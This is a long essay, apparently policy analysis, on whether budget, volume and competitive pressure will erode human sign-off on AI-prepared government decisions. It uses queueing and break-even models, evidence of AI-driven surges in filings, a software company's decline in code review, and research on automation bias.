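# Competitive pressure to remove human approval from AI-run government administration

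## What human sign-off is and why competition might remove it

Much of government work is making decisions about particular people and firms, such as who gets a permit, benefit or licence and who pays a fine. Most significant decisions of this kind require human sign-off, which means that an identified official must approve them before they take effect. This step drew little notice while preparing a case took much longer than approving it. AI systems can now prepare many kinds of case in minutes, which makes the official's approval look slow. Some of these systems, known as agentic AI or AI agents, carry out a whole series of actions towards a goal with little or no step-by-step instruction.

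In May 2026 Ankur Saini, chief product and technology officer for several units of the US Department of Transportation, told a conference in Virginia that he saw no option but for the human to get out of the loop for the most ambitious uses of AI. "Otherwise your human will always be your limiting factor," he said. According to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*, he wanted to offload "benign decisions" to agents, which would ask trucking companies for documents and take over other low-risk tasks. Earlier in the year Justin Ubert, another official in the department, had said that many people see humans as a "choke point" (Undark, 2026). In October Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Agriculture Department, said that government no longer has the resources to keep a human in the loop, as Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*.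 But he would let agents run alone only with minimal privileges and under continuous monitoring.

Saini and Rojas complained that human approval takes too much time or too many staff, but neither called it worthless. Their complaint will probably grow stronger as the software gets faster. The question is whether such pressure, from budgets, emergencies and rivalry with other governments, will remove human approval from administration even where it does some good and most of the people concerned would rather keep it.

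### What sign-off does

*Humans in the Loop*, by the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), lists nine reasons why policymakers put a person into an algorithmic decision. The most obvious is to catch errors, and the paper distinguishes several kinds. An output can be factually wrong. It can be right for people in general but wrong for a particular person because the system has no data on their circumstances. It can also fit the data well but carry a bias that the law or the public rejects.

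Errors at Michigan's unemployment insurance agency give some indication of how much a human reviewer might catch. Without human involvement, the agency's MIDAS system flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check and, when they didn't reply, began to take their tax refunds and wages. A later audit found that 93 percent of these fraud findings were wrong. When a human reviewer took part, 44 percent were wrong. Some of the difference may reflect which cases reached a reviewer, and an error rate of 44 percent still makes human review a poor safeguard.

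Sign-off also makes a particular person responsible for a decision. Crootof and colleagues think it fair to hold the approver responsible if she has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. Without those, she may become what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash and shielding those who designed or bought the system.

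A human official can also give reasons to the person affected by a decision and listen to their objections. Some people regard an important decision made by a machine alone as an affront to dignity. Crootof and colleagues cite one study in which respondents saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved, though they cared far more about where the data behind the decision came from than about who or what made it.

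Two other items on the list complicate the case for sign-off. One is friction. A person who slows the process down can be useful when the harm comes from decisions arriving faster than anyone can react. On this view, the limiting factor Saini describes is sometimes a benefit. The other is what the three authors call the stand-in role, in which a person is included mainly to show that somebody did something about the risks of automation. They suspect that many humans in the loop currently fill this role. The public would lose very little if such a person were removed.

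### One permit, with and without a signature

In an invented case, a café owner applies to put six tables on the pavement. An officer checks that the form is complete, compares the drawing with the city's rules on clearance, and drafts an approval with reasons. A second official, who has the authority to grant permits, reads the draft. She notices that the drawing leaves out a bus stop that the city moved last spring, and sends it back. When she finally signs, her name is on the letter. If she had refused, the owner would have known whom to ring, and if a wheelchair user later cannot get past the tables, the city will know who approved them.

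If an AI system does the first officer's work, the draft is ready in minutes and then waits a week for the second official. The obvious next step is to let the system issue the permit itself. The owner would have his answer the same day, which is a real gain. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, argues for rebuilding public services around agents, and permits in minutes are among the prospects he discusses in ChinaTalk's *The Agentic State*. Virginia has used agentic AI to scan regulatory documents and cut permit processing times by nearly 80 percent, if the headline figure in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* is right. Faster preparation can deliver a good part of such gains with the human signature still in place, though how much depends on how long files wait for approval.

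If no official has to sign, nobody spots the missing bus stop. The owner got what he wanted and has no reason to complain, and the wheelchair user was never a party to the case. The mistake stands until it affects somebody, and by then the city has a log file and a supplier but no official who judged the tables safe. If the system wrongly refuses the owner, he does have a reason to object, but he must work out for himself that it misread his drawing and then find a person with the authority to look again.

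### The ladder from full approval to none

Several arrangements fall between requiring a human signature on every permit and requiring none. The list below orders them from most human approval to least.

| Arrangement | What a person does | In the café permit office |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every case | Approves each decision before it takes effect | An official signs every permit and every refusal |
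| Approval of exceptions | Approves only cases that a rule or the system flags; the rest take effect at once | An official signs only permits for busy streets |
| Sampling | Examines a share of cases, chosen at random | An official checks one permit in fifty, usually after issue |
| Supervision | Watches the stream of decisions and may step in | An official follows a dashboard and can halt the system |
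| Review on request | Looks at a case only if the affected party asks | An official reopens a refusal when the owner objects |
| No review | Nothing | The system's answer is final |

Officials usually say a person is "in the loop" when she must approve each decision, and "on the loop" when she supervises and may intervene but decisions go ahead without her approval. In selective review, a person examines only some cases, such as when she approves exceptions or checks a sample.

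The order reflects how much a person approves, which is not quite the same as how well each arrangement protects people. If the system picks the exceptions, an error it cannot detect never reaches the official, but a random sample will eventually turn up a common error of that kind. An office can also use several arrangements at once, for instance by having an official sign refusals and check a sample of approvals.

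Many public bodies are not equipped to supervise AI agents. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner reviewed the literature and interviewed civil servants. They found that traditional oversight relies on separate compliance units and one-off approvals, while agents need continuous supervision. PYMNTS reports that fewer than a third of US federal agencies have a documented procedure for switching an agent off, although more than half plan to try agents out.

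British law has recently moved toward review on request. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes a 2025 reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*). The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) lists safeguards that include ways to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. All of these depend on the affected person acting, and the wheelchair user in the café case would have had no decision of her own to contest.

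### When the signature stays and the examination goes

An office can weaken human sign-off openly, by changing its rules. The Transportation Department has not done so for its most formal decisions. DOT's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), dated three months after Saini's remarks, requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate any AI results used for a final action document. A unit that wants to depart from the policy must apply for a waiver, with a justification, a time limit and milestones for returning to compliance. Removing human review this way would leave a paper record that a court, a journalist or a legislator could find.

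Rubber-stamping, in which a person gives the required signature without really examining the case, leaves no such trail. Human involvement is meaningful when the person has the time, information and authority to change the outcome. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* asks whether someone can exercise real influence over the decision before it applies, or simply passes on what the system produced. The document deals with recruitment, mostly by private employers, but its worked example would also fit a benefits office. Software scores applicants red, amber or green, and the manager is trained to review all of them. He studies the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a human clicked the button, but considers the greens in the same batch to have had a proper human review.

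Most employers the ICO dealt with believed they had meaningful human involvement, but the evidence it saw suggested otherwise. So an organisation's assurance that a human decides is weak evidence that one does. The standard for public bodies is similar. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, says human review must be timely, meaningful and competent, and more than a token gesture.

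Even conscientious officials may stop checking what they approve, partly because of cost and partly out of habit. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* points out that one more AI output costs very little to produce, while accountability requires attention to each case, and that organisations respond by keeping up the appearance of responsibility. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Nicolas Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people whose AI assistant gave them direct answers came to rely on it more over time, and then missed even its obvious errors.

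### The claim, link by link

The prediction that competition will remove sign-off is a chain of separate claims, and each could turn out false.

The pressure to remove human approval starts with speed, because AI makes review the slowest step. If an officer needs six hours to prepare a file and her superior needs twenty minutes to approve it, approval takes about 5 percent of the total time. If software prepares the file in two minutes, the same twenty minutes make up about 90 percent. More files may also arrive, because applicants have AI too. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, filed one freedom-of-information request in seven years and then five in two weeks. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that agencies can have the promised automation only to the extent that they relax oversight, since real oversight uses up the time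 the tool was supposed to save. This would be wrong if AI sped up review as much as drafting. It would matter little where site visits or legal notice periods hold up most cases, or where agencies spent the savings on more reviewers.

The argument then requires that efficiency demands, emergencies and rivalry each reward removing human approval because it is slow. A budget office sees the reviewer's salary now, while errors surface later and often affect someone else's budget. But the agency can end up paying for them. Michigan reversed about 44,000 fraud cases and refunded $21 million, and an agency that considered such sums in advance might decide that reviewers cost less than the errors. Agencies that kept reviewing their cases after deep cuts would be evidence against this part of the claim. In an emergency, delay itself does harm, so people accept shortcuts. Crises in which approval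 steps survived or multiplied would be evidence against that part.

It is harder to show that rivalry is the reason governments drop human approval. In the feared race to the bottom, governments each lower a standard to gain an advantage until all are worse off than if none had. Showing this requires a case where a government dropped approval because a rival had done so or was about to, rather than because it wanted faster permits for its own reasons. Rivalry would favor keeping approval if governments attracted firms by promising decisions that a named official stands behind.

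The last part of the claim is that each small removal makes the next one easier. This would create a ratchet, in which changes made under pressure are not fully undone when the pressure ends. It could happen because the people who knew how to examine a case move on, or because officials cite a year without approval and without obvious problems as a reason to take the next step. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) argues that temporary pressure to modernise can create lasting vulnerability, and advises governments to roll back crisis-driven expansions selectively. Its main concern, though, is the related problem of insiders and later leaders learning to exploit standardised approval criteria. Reversals would be evidence against a ratchet. Michigan, for example, committed to involving a human in every fraud determination, though only after a class action.

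Rubber-stamping needs much less of this chain. Review capacity is the number of cases that reviewers can examine in a given time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds this capacity, at least where capacity grows slowly and outsiders can submit material easily. This can happen without a rival government or a rule change.

Saini and Rojas, among others, favour taking people out of low-risk work and relying on monitoring and tight limits on what the software may do. Others expect harm because they think efficiency will erode human judgment while the procedure stays in place, which Spatola calls "procedural theater". In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist James Broughel (2026) warns that agencies with unchanged incentives may use AI to produce better-looking justifications instead of better decisions. A third group expects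 institutions to hold. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI, "done right", can help people exercise judgment over material they could not otherwise master, and so would increase how much they can review as well as how much they have to. Some officials rule out removal altogether. Melody Bell of the Energy Department said at the conference where Saini spoke, "We'll never take the human being out of the equation."

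## How human review becomes the bottleneck

An office's daily review capacity is the number of reviewers times the minutes each spends reviewing per day, divided by the minutes each case takes. A hypothetical licensing office has 100 reviewers, who each spend 6 hours a day reading draft decisions and either signing them or sending them back. Together they have 36,000 minutes of review time a day. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, they can review 3,000 cases a day.

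Suppose volume then rises tenfold, to 30,000 cases a day. The office could add 900 reviewers to its current 100, cut review time to 72 seconds a case, or have people review only one case in ten. It could also combine these, but with twice the staff and half the time per case, reviewers would still manage only 12,000 cases a day, and the other 18,000 would leave the office unreviewed.

Only hiring more reviewers keeps full human sign-off. If reviewers examine one case in ten, the other nine get no human review. A reviewer with 72 seconds per case can read the recommendation and perhaps glance at one supporting document, so her signature is close to a rubber stamp.

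### Why delays grow before the office is full

Delays begin well below 3,000 cases a day. Applications arrive in clumps, and some take forty minutes while others take three, so piles form even when staff could cope with the average. In the simplest model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, one reviewer handles cases that arrive at random and vary randomly in length. If u is the share of her capacity in use, she has an average of u/(1−u) cases on her desk. A new case has to wait for all of them, at an average of 12 minutes each, so the average wait is 12 × u/(1−u) minutes. As u approaches 1, she has less spare time to work off a pile, and the average wait grows without limit.

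| Cases a day, whole office | Share of capacity in use | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 2,400 | 80% | 48 minutes |
| 2,700 | 90% | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| 2,850 | 95% | 3 hours 48 minutes |
| 2,970 | 99% | 19 hours 48 minutes, or over three working days |

Going from 2,700 cases to 2,970 adds a tenth to the work but makes the wait eleven times as long. If the office at 99 percent of capacity exempts one case in ten from review, the average wait falls from more than three working days to about an hour and forty minutes. The first small exemption therefore shortens the wait far more than later ones, which a manager under pressure to cut delays will notice.

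The table assumes that each reviewer has her own pile of cases. If all 100 reviewers share a single queue, waits stay short until the office is much closer to full capacity, because somebody is nearly always about to finish a case. Beyond that point, waits still rise steeply.

When cases arrive faster than staff can review them, the backlog keeps growing and the average wait never stabilizes. At 3,300 cases a day, the hypothetical office falls 300 behind daily. After a year of 250 working days, it has 75,000 unreviewed cases, or 25 days' work for the whole staff. At 30,000 cases a day, it would reach that backlog in under three days.

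Real agencies also receive more work than they can process, even without AI. US federal agencies received 1,707,197 freedom-of-information requests in fiscal year 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Summary of Fiscal Year 2025 Annual FOIA Reports Published*. They processed 1,635,055, which was a record but about 72,000 fewer than they received.

### A ceiling on the gain from faster drafting

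If a case in the hypothetical office takes 60 minutes to draft and 12 to review, it uses 72 minutes of staff time. A machine that drafts instantly cuts this to 12 minutes, a sixfold gain. A better machine cannot improve on that while review still takes 12 minutes. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, which says that the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1 divided by the share of the work that is not sped up, here 12/72, or one sixth.

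As the drafting software gets faster, the reviewer takes up a larger share of the total time, so she looks worse to a budget office even though her own work is no slower or less useful. That share does not show whether she catches enough errors in her 12 minutes to justify the cost.

Even the sixfold gain depends on retraining the drafters as reviewers. An office that spends 60 minutes drafting for every 12 minutes of review needs five drafters per reviewer, so this one, with 100 reviewers, would have 500 drafters. If they all retrained, 600 people could review 18,000 cases a day, six times the old figure. If the agency lets them go instead, the office costs much less to run but can approve no more cases than before. If volume rose tenfold, 12,000 cases a day would go unreviewed even with full retraining.

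A tool that helped reviewers check cases would raise the limit on output. If it halved review time to 6 minutes, the original 100 reviewers could handle 6,000 cases a day, and the maximum gain would be twelvefold.

### People outside government have AI too

Some of the extra volume comes from cases that agencies start themselves, such as fines and fraud notices, because AI drafting lets them start more. Applications, objections and complaints come from the public, who can use the same tools to submit more.

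To apply to a government office, people have to find out what they are entitled to, fill in forms, gather documents and put up with a process that can be wearing or humiliating. AI can reduce all of this effort. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) expect requests to rise as a result, since people tend to apply when the likely benefit exceeds the effort. Before chatbots, reports rose by 33 percent when Boston introduced an app for requesting city services. Companies that file claims for a share of the proceeds have an even stronger reason to use AI. In *The future of government in an agent-driven world*, Donaldson summarises a similar argument by Tom Loosemore of the consultancy Public Digital, that the effort of applying used to limit demand, but AI agents don't tire of filling in forms.

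Schmitz and colleagues searched for surges in demand for government services in 12 countries. They started with 2,288 candidate services and kept only the 84 cases, in 11 jurisdictions, where officials or a reputable outside source attributed a change in demand to AI. Government officials made that attribution in 58 of the cases. Some German social courts, for instance, attribute most of a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-written claims.

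Half of the 84 cases involved both more requests and more complicated ones, and these two effects multiply. If the invented office receives 50 percent more cases a day (4,500 instead of 3,000) and each takes 50 percent longer (18 minutes instead of 12), the daily work grows from 36,000 minutes to 81,000, or 2.25 times as much. Some submissions to the German courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. HSJ's *Trusts see surge in AI-generated complaints* reports that complaints teams at English hospital trusts face AI-written letters of up to dozens of pages, with inaccurate legal arguments and invented facts. A careful official has to check such claims before dismissing them.

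The Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal, used to receive 30,000 to 31,000 applications a year, and its president, Adam Hatcher, expected 53,000 to 54,000 for the year to June 2026, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026). As a test, Hatcher told a chatbot that he had just been dismissed and asked what he could do. Within ten minutes he had an application ready to file, and a witness statement took one more minute. At least 40 percent of applicants admit to using AI, and he thinks the true share is higher.

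Hatcher put the growth in the tribunal's workload at 75 percent over three years and the necessary budget cut at about 11 percent. Together these would leave the tribunal with roughly half as much money per case as before.

In a speech covered by iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*, Hatcher said "the only reasonable inference" is that AI is the main cause. That may be a little strong, because the Fair Work Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) also lists unusually large cases about pay and conditions, and roughly 1,400 disputes over jurisdiction that followed a court ruling. More people now represent themselves, but that could itself be an effect of AI. The tribunal's August guidance, relayed by Wolters Kluwer (2026), describes how AI lowers barriers that used to make some applicants give up before filing.

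Other bodies report rises that are smaller or harder to interpret. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54 percent, and attributes the rise partly to AI tools that suggest the office to people looking for help. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026) reports that inquiries rose by only 19 percent, to 492, which means they fell from about 18 per hundred complaints to 14. Staff could have become more selective because they were short of time, or more of the complaints could have fallen outside the Ombudsman's remit. Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system* reports that the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, which the finance industry funds, received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23 percent. The authority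 is seeing more complaints written with AI.

British freedom-of-information requests show how easy it is to read too much into such numbers. Public bodies in central government received a record 94,526 requests in 2025, up from 83,041 the year before. Markson (2026), in *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*, reports this record alongside practitioners' accounts of AI-written requests that misquote the law. Requests to government departments alone rose by 21 percent. Rosenbaum (2026), in *Asking for more*, thinks AI was probably one cause among many. But in the first quarter of 2026 the total fell by 10 percent from a year earlier, to 20,592, according to the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026). People did not stop using chatbots that winter, so other factors must also affect the number of requests.

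A surge at one agency can also create more work for the bodies that hear complaints about it. In 2025/26, more than 10,000 people complained to the Information Commissioner's Office about how public bodies had handled their information requests, over 40 percent more than the year before. Local Government Lawyer quotes the regulator as saying that growing request volumes are "not necessarily being met with more resources". An agency that copes with its own surge by deciding faster or less carefully may shift the work to whoever hears the complaints.

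AI's share of the increase is uncertain. Only 25 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected include figures over time, and in some of those the rise began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They do not claim that AI caused the increases, and they describe the strain so far as moderate. In these cases, individual offices have seen increases of a fifth to three quarters, enough to push a busy office over capacity but far less than the tenfold rise in the invented example. A tenfold rise would more likely come from an agency's own software, or from agents that file applications without a person operating them, which do not yet appear in the 84 cases.

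### What happened to review at one software company

Software companies log every change to their code and every review of it, so they can measure what happens when drafting gets faster. Developers submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product. That review is fairly close to an official's approval of a draft decision.

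*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged (accepted) pull requests within twelve months, using AI tools without usage limits. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, adjusting for changes that affected the whole company. They estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. They are less sure of the size of this effect than of its direction, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

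Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. The company used all the options open to the invented office. It found more reviewers, spent less attention on each change and let more changes through without human review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a substantive review, in which a person wrote at least one comment, fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

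The number of substantive reviews per reviewer changed little, which these percentages don't show. Because volume tripled while the substantive share roughly halved, the number of substantive reviews rose by around two thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the surge, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer can read carefully and still approve without comment, so this doesn't prove rubber-stamping, but it looks much like what the capacity formula predicts if people have a fixed amount of real attention to give.

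Waiting times followed the same pattern. Nine out of ten pull requests with a substantive human review used to be finished within about 63 hours of the first piece of code. That figure rose to 114 hours at its worst and settled at around 73 in 2026. For all pull requests together, the delay peaked near 66 hours and then fell because fewer of them went through substantive human review. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by routing work around human review, not by reviewing faster. AI was reviewing most of the code by then, so the finding counts against the hope that checking tools will speed up human review as much as drafting tools speed up the rest of the work, at least at this company.

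Quality did not visibly suffer. The company undid no larger a share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely than usual to submit a bug fix soon after an AI-written change. These results lend some support to the view that much human review was unnecessary. The researchers treat them only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because the measures miss faults that surface slowly and code that becomes hard to maintain.

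Larger samples give a more mixed picture. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. Humans continued to review about 80 percent of those with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. Among people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line on every kind of change, including those without AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79 percent of the merged pull requests that people had written together with AI got no review or comment from anyone else.

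### Where the comparison with government fails

The company's managers could decide which changes needed human review. A public agency often can't, because a statute may name the official who must decide or restrict automated decisions. An overloaded agency is therefore less likely to drop review openly, as the company did for a third of the pull requests, and more likely to let cases queue or have officials sign them quickly. Australia's Fair Work Commission fits this pattern so far. It has shortened conciliation by dropping opening statements and ending a conference as soon as one side refuses to settle. It is also developing an AI assistant to help staff check workplace agreements for problems, but insists that a member of the tribunal will still decide whether to approve each one.

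Mistakes are also harder to see in benefits decisions than in code. Faulty code tends to crash or annoy users, and a developer can often undo the change in minutes. A wrongly refused benefit produces no error message, and the applicant may not know that the refusal was wrong, or may lose her home before an appeal succeeds. So the stable rate of undone code changes is poor evidence that a benefits office could review half as closely without harm, and an office that did so would have to search for its errors.

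Government reviewers are also harder to find than code reviewers. Any competent developer can review a colleague's code, which must have helped the company enlarge its pool of reviewers by half. An official who signs licences needs legal authority, training and a funded post, and several of the bodies facing surges have shrinking budgets.

Governments can discourage people from submitting, which a company that wants more output would not do. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had explicitly responded to AI in 56 percent of their 84 cases. In 14 cases they made submitting harder. The Japanese authorities blocked some submissions to a public consultation by IP address, and Australia considered bringing back fees for information requests. In 21 cases governments introduced AI tools, mostly for a single step such as spotting forged medical certificates. Fixes that would reduce the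 time each case takes, such as structured forms that reuse data the state already holds, often need new laws and can take years. Fees and limits work within weeks, and Schmitz and colleagues expect them to contain most surges. They can therefore let an agency keep human approval, but they also deter poorer and less confident applicants.

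## What a human reviewer adds to a machine's decision

Fees and submission limits protect reviewers' time but burden applicants, which makes sense only if the reviewers do some good. Human sign-off is slow, but a stronger argument against it is that a reviewer adds little to a good machine's decisions and may even make them worse.

### A break-even rule

If accuracy were all that mattered, a few numbers would settle whether review is worth its cost. Let p be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, d the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong decision, f the chance that she spoils a correct one, and L the loss from each wrong decision. Her corrections are worth pdL per case on average, and the decisions she spoils cost (1 − p)fL. Review pays when

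pdL − (1 − p)fL > cost of review and delay

Suppose a wrong decision costs $2,000, and the reviewer corrects 40 percent of errors but wrongly overturns 1 percent of correct decisions. If the machine is wrong in 5 percent of cases, then in every 100 cases she corrects two errors and introduces 0.95 new ones on average. Her review therefore prevents a net 1.05 wrong decisions per 100 cases, which saves $21 a case. If her time costs $60 an hour, a 12-minute review costs $12, leaving a gain of $9 a case before counting the cost of the delay.

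If the machine is wrong in only 1 percent of cases, the reviewer has one error to find in every 100 cases and finds it 40 percent of the time. In the same 100 cases, she changes about one correct decision to a wrong one. Review then loses $11.80 a case, so it would do harm even if it were free and instant.

| Machine's error rate | Value of corrections per case | Cost of spoiled decisions per case | Net value before paying for review |
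|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $80.00 | $18.00 | $62.00 |
| 5% | $40.00 | $19.00 | $21.00 |
| 1% | $8.00 | $19.80 | −$11.80 |
| 0.1% | $0.80 | $19.98 | −$19.18 |

With these numbers, free review breaks even at an error rate of about 2.4 percent, and review that costs $12 breaks even at about 3.9 percent. Below 2.4 percent, higher stakes don't make review worthwhile, because L multiplies both the gains and the damage. At a 1 percent error rate, the same reviewer does ten times as much harm to $20,000 decisions as to $2,000 ones. To avoid net harm at that rate while still catching 40 percent of errors, she could wrongly change no more than about one correct decision in 250.

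The value of a human review depends on the machine's error rate among the cases the reviewer sees. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. A machine that is wrong in 1 percent of all cases may be wrong in 10 percent of the unusual ones. At that rate, reviewing only the unusual cases would be worth $62 per case.

### What changes as the machine improves

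Even a reviewer who catches every error and introduces none is worth only pL per case, where p is the machine's error rate and L is the loss from each error. If L is $2,000 and the reviewer's time costs $1 a minute, her review is worth $20 at an error rate of 1 percent, which pays for twenty minutes of her time. At 0.1 percent it is worth $2, which pays for two minutes.

Her own performance will probably change too. Spatola found that people who rely on an AI assistant come to miss its obvious errors, which suggests that d falls as the machine becomes more dependable. But a reviewer who trusts the machine also spoils fewer of its correct decisions. If she approves everything, she takes up time without changing accuracy, whereas a conscientious reviewer with mediocre judgment can lower it by spoiling more decisions than she corrects.

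A review of research on risk scores in criminal courts (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026, in *Man and Machine*) helps explain where d and f come from. The algorithm predicts from recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. A judge has those too, and may notice things nobody recorded, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. She also responds to noise, such as the defendant's manner or her own tiredness. The unrecorded facts let her correct the machine's mistakes, while the noise leads her to overturn some of its good decisions.

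A better model can't supply facts that are missing from its records, so as models improve, missing information should account for a growing share of their errors. The official in the café example corrected such an error by remembering that the city had moved a bus stop. A reviewer who sees only the file the machine saw can't do this, so the efficiency argument for removing human approval is strongest in her case.

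### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats errors as if they occurred one case at a time, but a software fault can affect thousands of cases before anyone notices. The invented licensing office handles 750,000 cases a year at its original volume. At a 1 percent error rate, full review would cost it about $8.9 million a year in extra wrong decisions, not counting salaries. A single fault that produced another 6,000 wrong decisions would cost $12 million, and a reviewer who recognized the pattern in the first few days would prevent most of that. This is a good reason to have people look at cases, but a weaker one for making them sign every case, since a random check of one case in fifty would include about 120 of the 6,000.

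The rule also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose the machine accuses people of fraud, a wrongful accusation costs $10,000 in lost wages and legal trouble, and clearing a real fraudster costs $2,000. If 1 percent of the accusations are wrong, a reviewer who corrects 40 percent of those and mistakenly clears 1 percent of the guilty saves an average of about $20 a case, whereas she would do net harm if both mistakes cost the same.

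The rule also does not specify whose loss L is. An agency that counts only its own money may record a wrongful refusal as a saving.

### How well people correct machines

Lawmakers have mostly assumed that human reviewers can oversee algorithms effectively. Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Very few cite evidence that human oversight works.

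Green concluded from the available research that people can't reliably oversee automated decisions. They tend to follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it, a habit known as automation bias. When they depart from the advice, they often do so in the wrong cases. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Green mentions one exception, an evaluation in which staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a child-welfare screening tool.

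He wants agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. Otherwise, he argues, a nominal overseer makes a faulty system look acceptable. He does not conclude that machines should decide alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23).

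"When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful", a 2024 meta-analysis, compared people and AI working together with each working alone. In more than 95 percent of the systems it covered, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to human sign-off. When the AI alone outperformed the person alone, adding the person lowered performance (g = −0.54). When the person alone did better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46).

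In one of the experiments, adding a person helped on one task and hurt on another, although the AI was 73 percent accurate at both. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, and people with the AI reached 69 percent, four points below the AI alone. At classifying photographs of birds, people alone reached 81 percent and people with the AI reached 90 percent, seventeen points above the AI alone. If the hotel participants corrected 40 percent of the AI's errors, they must also have wrongly overruled about 20 percent of its correct answers. The bird participants must have corrected at least 63 percent of its errors.

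Few of these experiments used today's generative AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the 2024 analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to hope that human-AI teams were improving. The successor to that analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers, all on experiments with generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35).

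That result counts against human review, though the analysis has weaknesses. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the three researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results varied widely between experiments. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many experiments probably used models that developers have since replaced. Combinations of people and AI did better when each did separate parts of the work. The researchers warn that this association may not be causal, but it fits the idea that a person adds most when she contributes something the machine doesn't.

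Medical studies have found similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 percent and those without scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

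Better displays have not yet made people reliable at checking AI agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies. With a standard display that lists an agent's steps, participants missed small errors with large consequences. A redesigned display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. In the break-even rule, the new display reduces the time review takes but leaves its benefit about the same.

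It is uncertain how much of this applies to government offices. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on oversight is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. A benefits officer may know the local employers and be able to phone the claimant. In *Fault Lines* (2026), which is based on interviews in the UK public sector, a participant describes a social worker who had Microsoft's Copilot summarize an assessment and found that the summary described something completely different. If she hadn't read the summary, the client might have received the wrong care plan. This is only one anecdote, but the social worker could compare the summary with the assessment, which a reviewer who sees only the machine's output cannot do.

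### Judges who overrule the algorithm

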